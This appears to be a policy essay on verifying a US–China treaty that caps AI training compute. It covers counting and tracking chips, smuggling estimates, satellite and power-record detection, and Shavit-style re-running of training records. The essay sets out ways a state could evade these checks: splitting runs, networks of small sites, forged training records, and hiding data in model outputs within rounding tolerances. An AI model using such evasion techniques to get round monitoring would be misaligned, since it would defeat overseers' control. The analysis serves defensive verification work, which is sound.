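Numerical limits of this kind have precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits low enough that the signatories had to scrap dozens of large warships.

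Under one clause, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. This would make enforcement much simpler because nobody would have to prove intent, but the agreement would also treat a harmless run that lacked approval as a grave violation. The approval process is also very intrusive. Inspectors could not take data away, and the technical body would log access to it, but each government would still see the code and data behind its rival's medium-sized models and could block any of them. Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control suggests that states would resist this. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages.

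### Cases that strain the definitions

A developer that wants to stay legal will plan its runs to finish just under the limit, so small differences in counting matter. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission also lets companies leave out calculations that chips repeat to save memory, so a meter on the chips could show a higher total than an honest declaration.

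The compute total also depends on how a rule treats numerical precision. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The MIRI draft converts the total to 16-bit operations if that gives a higher figure, so a developer can't lower its count by doing fewer but more precise calculations. Rival states would need to write down such details in advance, whereas a regulator can settle them with a company later.

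Training by reinforcement learning includes inference, so the two are hard to separate. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference and can take most of the compute. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP for initial training, 6 × 10^23 for attempts and 10^23 for the resulting adjustments. The total of 1.5 × 10^24 exceeds a limit of 10^24, but if the attempts are not counted, the total is 9 × 10^23, which is under the limit.

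Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the initial training, partly because the later stages usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. They wrote before reasoning models made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. The European Commission's approach to generated training data is a better guide for a treaty. Under that approach, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as training, but its definitions leave unclear whether the attempts a model generates during that stage count. Even with a clear rule, the verifier would have to find out where the outputs went, because a data centre generating attempts does much the same work as one answering customers.

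Further training of a published model needs a separate rule. Anyone can download the weights of many models that were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If that original training counted, a hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned one of these models would break the limit. For models that predate the agreement, the MIRI draft therefore counts only the further training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP.

The European Commission faces a similar question in deciding whether a company that modifies someone else's model should take on the developer's duties. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling. A relative test is fair to companies, because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. In a treaty, though, it would permit the biggest modifications to the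 models trained with the most compute, which are generally the ones negotiators would worry about most.

A state could also split one run into many. It might stop at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, save the weights and call the next stage a new run, or it might train copies at several sites and average their weights. The European Commission would add up the compute behind all the weights that went into the final model. To apply that rule, a verifier would need the history of every model, including whether each run began with random weights or an earlier model's weights.

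The MIRI draft's definitions contain no such sum. Its inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller runs need no approval. A hundred 16-chip clusters could each do 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, for a combined 10^24. The draft would count them as one illegal cluster if they were working together, but an inspector who found one would see only a site of a permitted size. The quality of the merged model is uncertain, and the draft would restrict research into better ways of training across scattered sites.

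FLOP counts are least useful against distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model gains some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. It also leaves out the compute used to generate public data, because developers may be unable to distinguish generated data from other public data. If a treaty added the stronger model's training compute to the small model's total, it might put almost any model trained on recent web pages over the limit, since those pages may include stronger models' outputs.

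Rules about data would work better here. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques. Neither check would cover smaller runs.

If a licence depends on safety tests, the compute threshold determines only which training runs need a licence. Developers must at least partly train a model before they can test it, and someone could still steal or use a model that fails. A cheat could also describe forbidden training as safety testing, unless the agreement limited testing as well. The European Commission does not count compute used for evaluation, yet Heim and Koessler say thorough evaluators should train the model further to bring out its full abilities.

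### FLOP as a stand-in for danger

These rules are based on the compute used to train a model, while the agreement is meant to prevent dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler connect the two by adding to the scaling laws that models with lower prediction error tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose more risk. Every link from compute to risk is loose. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly, and the harm they do depends on who wants to misuse them and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

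They still think training compute is the best first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without learning how the model works. With a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules also gets a weaker model. But they want to use compute only to pick out models for closer study, and would then base the required precautions on tests of what those models can do.

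The choice of threshold matters more under a ban, whether at 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, because a model that nobody may train can't later be tested and cleared. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but say that no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Their argument is reasonable if one mistake could be irreversible. If governments could recover from a mistake, testing models before restricting them would block fewer harmless ones. A ban still has one practical advantage between rivals, because inspectors can check a compute total without agreeing on which abilities are dangerous.

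Critics doubt that compute is good enough even as a filter. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of thresholds. Their answer supports a rule that triggers tests, but it does little to justify an outright ban.

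A developer can also make up for less training with more inference by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24. These figures are illustrative, but a shift that large would cancel most of the difference between the strictest and loosest proposals. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, so the advantage of the largest models should shrink over time. If so, capping the largest runs might do little to keep frontier abilities rare.

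A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. The EU chose its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to pick out exceptional models, but by April 2026 it was about to cover tens of models, and the Commission had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The MIRI draft would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

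A training limit does not restrict the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is dangerous to run, governments must also control inference, and they expect this to be much harder to verify. In August 2025 they judged that it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. Developers have since trained far stronger models, which a limit on new training alone would not stop anyone from using.

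## Counting declared chips and finding hidden ones

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verifier's job into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that their owners never declared. If the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Inspectors can watch a known chip about as well at a small site as at a large one, but small sites are much harder to find.

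Finding hidden chips would be easier if every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site. Then the hidden stock could not grow after the agreement began, and it would shrink as chips wore out, so inspectors would mainly have to get the initial count right. But a state that expected an agreement could start hiding chips during the talks, so the count would have to include chips sold well before anyone signed.

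### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC usually makes the logic of a frontier AI chip, the part that does the arithmetic, using ASML's lithography machines. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic and supply it with data. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one unit, and Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can match TSMC's scale and quality at this step. Server makers mount the finished chips in machines, typically eight to a machine, and ship them to data centres.

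Inspectors could count chips at each step of production and compare the totals, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 silicon wafers with 60 large chips on each, 600,000 in all, and reports that 70 per cent of them work. Then 420,000 chips should arrive at the packaging plant. If 72 per cent really worked and the factory diverted the difference, 12,000 good chips would be missing from the accounts, enough for a data centre near the smallest size that satellites reliably find. So inspectors would have to watch the testing and the scrap as well as the output. They could also check the totals by counting memory stacks, because each AI chip needs several.

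Packaging is a good time to give each chip a permanent serial number, because its logic and memory stay together from then on. Koopmanschap and Barten want the record to start earlier, at fabrication, and to follow the chip through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored site. The parties would normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

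As a last resort, governments could halt production everywhere by closing only a handful of plants, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider this task technically solvable today. They leave out the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be enormous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that in 2026 some customers were offering twice the normal price to secure supplies from TSMC and the memory makers.

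A secret chip factory would bypass the whole system, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build one for frontier chips, because the plants are too large and complex. If cruder chips became good enough for a violation, a secret factory would be more feasible, though still bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

China's own production is harder to account for because it doesn't pass through TSMC. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. Chinese chipmakers also still need foreign lithography machines (of an older type than ASML's most advanced) and high-bandwidth memory, as IFP points out in arguing for tighter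 controls on both. While they do, the suppliers' sales records give a rough upper limit on Chinese output. Once Chinese firms can make the machines and memory themselves, only inspectors inside the factories could count the chips.

Even a small share of world output can matter. If 5 per cent of those 750,000 chips went missing, and each was half as fast as an H100, the hidden stock would equal almost 19,000 H100s.

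### Registries, inspections and location checks

A chip registry would list the serial number, owner and location of every chip, and owners would have to report each sale, move or disposal. Inspectors would visit a site, pick chips at random from the list and check that chips with those serial numbers are there. The sample can be small. If a site declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. But this only tests whether declared chips are where the registry lists them.

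Export enforcement has already produced something close to a real audit. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs after its founding in 2023, according to press reports used in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The comparison left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for but did not show where they were, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

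Inspectors who visit a site once also learn little about what happens there the following month. A broker's order for a Chinese company was so large that Nvidia inspected the installation in person, yet Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order among those allegedly smuggled.

Remote location checks could cover the time between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

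Location checks are precise enough to show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company has not gone to Beijing. They are far too coarse to tell two buildings in the same city apart, which a verifier would often want to do for chips a state holds on its own soil. They also fail if the government that controls a chip can extract its key. They are therefore most useful for catching diverted exports. Within a rival's territory, they mainly give inspectors a reason to visit when a chip stops responding.

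### The chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. That figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, since the Epoch AI essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The essay estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation, because chips take roughly three months to enter use after sale.

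| Owner | Millions |
|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 |
| Chinese owners, as a group | 1.12 |
| Others, including small firms and unknown owners | 3.36 |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in the last two rows. That would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about a month to pass 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold anyone has proposed for a ban. The largest hidden cluster should be much smaller than this limit, because one state would have to hold nearly all the missing chips to reach it, and many probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into.

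The limit isn't strict, though, because it's possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses vendors' revenue, company statements and analysts' estimates, all of which record purchases. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 per cent of the world's stock to particular sites, although it looked only for the largest ones. A government could also cheat with chips that its own companies had bought openly, if it managed to keep them out of the declaration. Companies often build data centres abroad, so an agreement would have to specify which state declares, for example, a chip that an American firm keeps in Malaysia.

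Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table's figure for China excludes these chips, so the country's real stock may have been closer to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Public allegations account for almost 300,000 of the smuggled total, and most of these allegations have not been tested in court. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the smuggling had been noticed by reporters and prosecutors. It chose 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of about 530,000. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each sells, gives about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but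 some of the same cases inform both estimates.

Records can reveal even small chip purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought over about seven months. It also traced 50 diverted shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. American prosecutors allege that a single scheme diverted far more, $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

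A treaty's inspectors would have advantages that these investigators lacked, including access to Chinese customs and company records, but they would face a government instead of private traders. We can't tell from the smuggling estimates which difference would matter more. The estimates do show that hundreds of thousands of chips can move without their makers knowing where they end up.

The opening count gets harder with every year of delay. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, cumulative sales would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A count that missed 1 per cent of that capacity would miss 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 200,000 a year earlier.

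China would be more exposed to such errors than the United States, so it could reasonably ask for a more accurate count. IFP estimates that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. This concentration would help Chinese inspectors, because five companies' books would cover most of the stock. But if inspectors missed 1 per cent of the compute in each country, about 150,000 H100-equivalents would remain hidden in the United States and fewer than 20,000 in China.

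American officials would start from a less certain baseline. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question in its title as unanswered. The newsletter tried both adding up chips from every known source and working backwards from the compute that Chinese developers need to train and serve their models.

### What satellites and power records can find

Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how this clue disappears as sites get smaller.

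| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nearly half of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a building that small is therefore a good reason to look closer. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like any other business with air conditioning.

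The evidence for putting the limit near 10 MW comes largely from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are a very small sample, and the classifier was not tested on any between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts.

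A perfect score above 10 MW does not show how useful the classifier would be in a search, either. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of ten million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads.

The satellite detection limit is also in terms of power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents with today's equipment would hold about 26,000 after two years and 65,000 after four. Even if satellites kept finding every 10 MW site, smaller sites could hold more and more compute undetected.

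All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten's range for concealed sites, 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, is a judgement, and they stress that little research supports it. They think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a cluster in a disguised or underground site on land than on the seabed.

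Electricity records can supplement the images. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which most commercial buildings don't, and a constant load of 10 MW is easy to see in a utility's accounts. But such a load doesn't prove that the customer is running AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Power records work best as a second filter, to find buildings that look ordinary but use far more electricity than their neighbours. They also require the utility's cooperation, and a government hiding a data centre is unlikely to provide accurate records of its power supply.

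Other technical methods are less useful for finding hidden chips. The heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, so an agency monitoring outside networks would detect little of it. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't search a whole country.

Suppliers' records may help reveal undeclared data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing these records with the list of declared sites. They also suggest that inspectors check declared buildings against their plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure there are no hidden rooms full of chips.

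### People who know about a hidden site

Large clusters need a lot of human attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues cite this to show why a sealed underwater cluster would be impractical, since technicians often have to clean or reconnect network parts by hand. For the same reason, a secret cluster of that size on land would need staff who came back every day and could see what was in the building. Builders, equipment suppliers and the researchers themselves would also know something about it.

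Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and think states could have them in place within a year, whereas most of the technical methods need much more research. These sources include spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by an international authority. Some proposals also include tracking where leading AI researchers work, since a covert project would have to recruit people with rare skills. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an essay in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical spying cheap and disinformation widespread.

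In either country, an employee who told foreign inspectors about a secret military programme could be charged with espionage, and a promise from the same government to protect whistleblowers would be worthless. An agreement could let staff speak to inspectors without a minder present, or guarantee them asylum abroad, but a government that planned to cheat would resist both. Fewer people know about a small site, so human sources are also less useful for finding sites too small for satellites to detect.

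### Networks of small sites

A cheater could spread a forbidden training run over many sites that each stay below the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. To make this harder, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also limiting each site to 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Sixteen H100s have exactly that much, so the added limit affects chips with more memory relative to their speed than the H100. MIRI calculates that it would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force the cheater to use five times as many sites.

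The hidden network would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI argues that someone would reveal the network, or that inspectors would find one site and evidence there leading to the rest. It also expects the initial chip count to leave too few spare chips to build such a network.

If each site in a network of 20,000 has only a one in a thousand chance of exposure in a year, discovery is practically certain. The calculation comes from a simulator that extends published experiments to untested scales, but even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the network would still be very hard to keep secret.

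The argument is much weaker for smaller violations. About a thousand H100s, spread across 63 sites of 16 chips each, could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month if slow connections between sites did not reduce their performance. At the same rate of exposure, the sites would have about a 6 per cent chance of discovery in a year. A thousand chips is also only 0.005 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, far too few to show up in the opening count.

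Random inspections would help only if other evidence had narrowed the search. If the 63 sites were among 10,000 suspicious buildings and inspectors visited 500 of them, they would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one site. If the sites were hidden among a million ordinary commercial buildings, 500 visits would give them a 3 per cent chance.

How much this matters depends on what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do. Dozens of existing models were trained with more, so a single secret run would not have given a state much that it lacked in 2025. It would matter more if better algorithms let a run of that size produce a dangerous model.

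### How far a covert project would lag

Some chips will probably escape any count, so the agreement's value depends partly on how much a state could do with them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives an optimistic answer. In the plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July, the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply and delay superintelligence until 2040.

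The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text. Giant data centres are easy to see, and investigators could trace most of the other chips through customer records. The project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it used the remaining 1.5 per cent to build the most dangerous AI it could.

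The AI Futures Project estimates with 80 per cent confidence that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In one branch of its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has 200 million. Roughly half of those 200 million are used for AI research and development, so the open projects have about 200 times as much compute for this work. The covert project makes much slower progress because developers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. The AI Futures Project also assumes that few new algorithms leak to the covert project, and says that its staff had differing intuitions about the estimates.

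In Gan's model of a pause, a secret programme catches up within a year. This result differs so much from Plan A's partly because Gan assumes the programme's compute keeps doubling every six months, whereas in Plan A inspectors cut off the supply of new chips. If tracking new chips can turn a breakout time of months into one of years, it may be the most valuable part of the system, even though the search for hidden sites is more likely to fail. Neither model has been tested against a real covert project, and AI research is hard to predict over a decade.

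A small share of the world's chips can also be a large amount of compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100s would pass 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. A count could miss that many chips and still be a success under Plan A, but the state hiding them would be able to break every training ban proposed so far. Plan A can tolerate this because its monitored projects keep advancing, so a covert project would start far behind and have to progress faster than they do to catch up. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, the monitored projects would stop advancing, and the same 500,000 chips might be running the most advanced AI project in the world. An agreement to stop frontier training would therefore need a much more complete count than an agreement to slow it down.

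## Checking training records by re-running them

Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for, so a state could declare every chip it owns and still use some of them for a forbidden training run. The verifier could ask for training records, but a state willing to break the agreement would also be willing to forge them. The records can be tested because training is a computation. Anyone with suitable chips and the same starting weights, data and settings can repeat part of it and check whether the result matches the records.

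### Shavit's protocol

In Shavit's 2023 design, chips keep traces of their own work, so the prover can't simply leave a run out of its records. The design has five steps.

1. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a cluster holds a portion of the weights. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies that portion to storage. If the schedule were predictable, the prover could swap in false weights just beforehand.
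2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. The hash stays on the chip or goes to the verifier, and the prover keeps the copy.
3. For every training run, the prover saves the settings, the training data in the order used, and regular checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights. It gives the verifier hashes of this record, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.
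4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A prover that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.
5. For each snapshot the inspectors find, the prover must produce a training record that leads to it. The verifier tests the record by re-running parts of it in a jointly trusted facility, which both sides have inspected and which releases only a verdict.

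In the last step, the verifier starts from a checkpoint and repeats the next k training steps. If the prover's record gives the weights W at the end of that segment and the verifier gets W′, the segment passes when

‖W − W′‖ < ε,

meaning that the two sets of weights differ by less than a small tolerance. Once a record has passed, the verifier can add up its compute and compare the total with the agreed limit.

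The protocol relies on firmware in chips that the prover physically controls. Shavit accepts that an attacker with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security, and counts on inspectors to notice the damage. Many older chips lack the necessary features. The firmware also can't distinguish training a model from simulating the climate, so Shavit would exempt some chips until that problem is solved. In the meantime, the verifier would know where the exempt chips were but little about what they did.

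### How many chips to inspect

If a fraction f of the chips did forbidden work, n random checks will find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

As with the search for missing chips at a declared site, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection when f is 1 per cent, and about 3,000 give the same chance when f is 0.1 per cent. The size of the stock affects the number of checks needed only by changing f. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1 per cent of a stock of 100,000, but only 0.01 per cent of a stock of 10 million, and finding it there would take about 30,000 checks.

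Shavit's formula derives f from the size of the run. Suppose a rule forbids runs above H operations, each chip can do a operations a day, the state has C chips, and inspectors come every T days. A run of H operations that fits between two inspections must use at least H/(aTC) of the chips. If each chip takes r snapshots a day on average, it will have taken at least one in that time with probability 1 − e^(−rT). To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must therefore check at least

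s = ln(1 − p) / ln[1 − (H/aTC)(1 − e^(−rT))]

chips per visit. The table gives Shavit's results for monthly visits, a 90 per cent chance of detection and H100 chips at full speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

By the same formula, enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 7,600 inspections a year for 100,000 chips, roughly a hundred times as many as a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation, so Shavit guarantees these detection rates only for runs that reach twice the limit.

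Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. If the global stock equaled 30 million H100s and each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the job would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The stock has grown faster than this estimate assumed. If it reaches 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, the same job would take almost 400 inspectors, and enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take almost 4,000.

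All these figures assume the verifier will recognise a forbidden run once it finds a chip that took part. If re-running exposed only half the forged records, inspectors would need about twice as many checks. If the prover had a method of forgery that always worked, no number of checks would be enough.

### Forged records

Shavit's last step comes from "proof of learning", a technique for settling who owns a model. In an ownership dispute, the likely forger is a thief who has the finished weights but doesn't know how training went. Under a treaty, the forger is the party that did the training, so it knows the real history and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run.

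Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier has to check a sample. If the record of a run has 1,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes 30 per cent of the original compute, and would probably expose a prover that had falsified ten. But the prover might need only one false segment. It could record an honest run up to some point, and then claim that a few hundred steps produced weights that actually took weeks of further training. A random sample of 300 segments has only a 30 per cent chance of including the false one. The original proof-of-learning scheme used a rule of thumb to pick which segments to re-run, but later papers described forgeries that get past it.

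Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for each check. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks use 0.3 per cent of the training compute, but the prover has to store 100,000 checkpoints. Each checkpoint may take up terabytes, so a single training run could require hundreds of petabytes of storage.

Shavit suggests two rules that would make forgery harder. Every run would have to start from random weights generated by a public method from a short seed, so a prover couldn't present the second half of a long run as a new one. The prover would also have to log a hash of its data and settings before training began, so a forger would have to commit to a false history without knowing which weights the chips would later capture. The second rule doesn't fit reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during training.

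*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as a protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. The paper adds a test that doesn't repeat any training. The test relies on a model temporarily overfitting to examples it has just seen, so that for a while it predicts them unusually well. If a record lists data that the model never trained on, the next checkpoint should show no such improvement on that data. In experiments, the paper's checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof of learning.

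A government could still invent new attacks. Shavit would require the prover to commit to its record before it knows how the verifier will test it, so the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. Secret tests are difficult to use in a jointly trusted facility, where each side wants to read any software that will handle its secrets. The verifier could reveal a test after the prover had committed to its record, but the prover would know about that test the next time.

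### Network taps and data fingerprints

Network taps avoid the need to trust the prover's chips. Baker and colleagues propose placing them between the chips, where they could monitor even hardware without security features. Someone still has to develop the software to analyse the traffic between the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, with taps only on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the prover stores the data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must deliver the matching data to a jointly trusted facility, which re-runs the work and compares the outputs. If the prover has altered the data, the hashes won't match.

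Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so that the prover can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that nobody has changed them. The device also removes places where the prover could hide a message. It overwrites unused parts of data packets with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.

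These taps are meant to keep the results of a forbidden training run from leaving the data centre, not to stop the run itself. This is hard because a model's ordinary answers can carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, with the usual approximate checks, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The prover could also leak data by faking hardware failures, but only about a kilobit a day. Some results are also much smaller than a model, such as a short piece of advice or code from a secretly trained system that stays in the building.

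The design assumes there is no other way out, such as a radio signal. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far they have tested the idea only in a software simulation that is far too slow for a real data centre.

### Rounding errors and exact matches

The 0.1 bits per token come from rounding. Chips store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the chip adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. An honest re-run can therefore give slightly different numbers.

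Verifiers have dealt with this by accepting approximate matches. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a fine-tuning job into blocks that a customer can re-run separately. The hashes of the stored data must match exactly, but the recomputed numbers only have to be close.

A tolerance gives a cheat room to hide data or extra work and blame the difference on rounding. It can also produce false alarms, which add up as more samples are checked. If each check wrongly rejects an honest record one time in a thousand, 3,000 checks will produce three false accusations on average.

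Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that most of this apparent noise is predictable. Cankaya ran open models repeatedly with two widely used inference programs, without the special settings that force repeatable results. The outputs were identical to the last bit as long as the chip type, software, number format, batch size (how many requests the chips process together) and division of the model among chips stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers to a shared total in whatever order the processors finish.

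Different generations of Nvidia chips gave different results, so Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates their rounding. It reproduced every number that A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips computed for the feed-forward block, a main component of a model's layers, when they used Nvidia's CUTLASS library. It also worked with the library that standard software uses, except for some very short inputs on the H100. Cankaya reproduced a complete model's results only for the A100, using a small model with 4 billion weights and inputs of up to 250 tokens.

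Exact checks of inference would need little computing power. If a prover misreported 0.1 per cent of its requests, re-running 3,200 requests chosen at random would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it. Cankaya's figures imply that a few dozen ordinary server processors could re-run that many every day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token.

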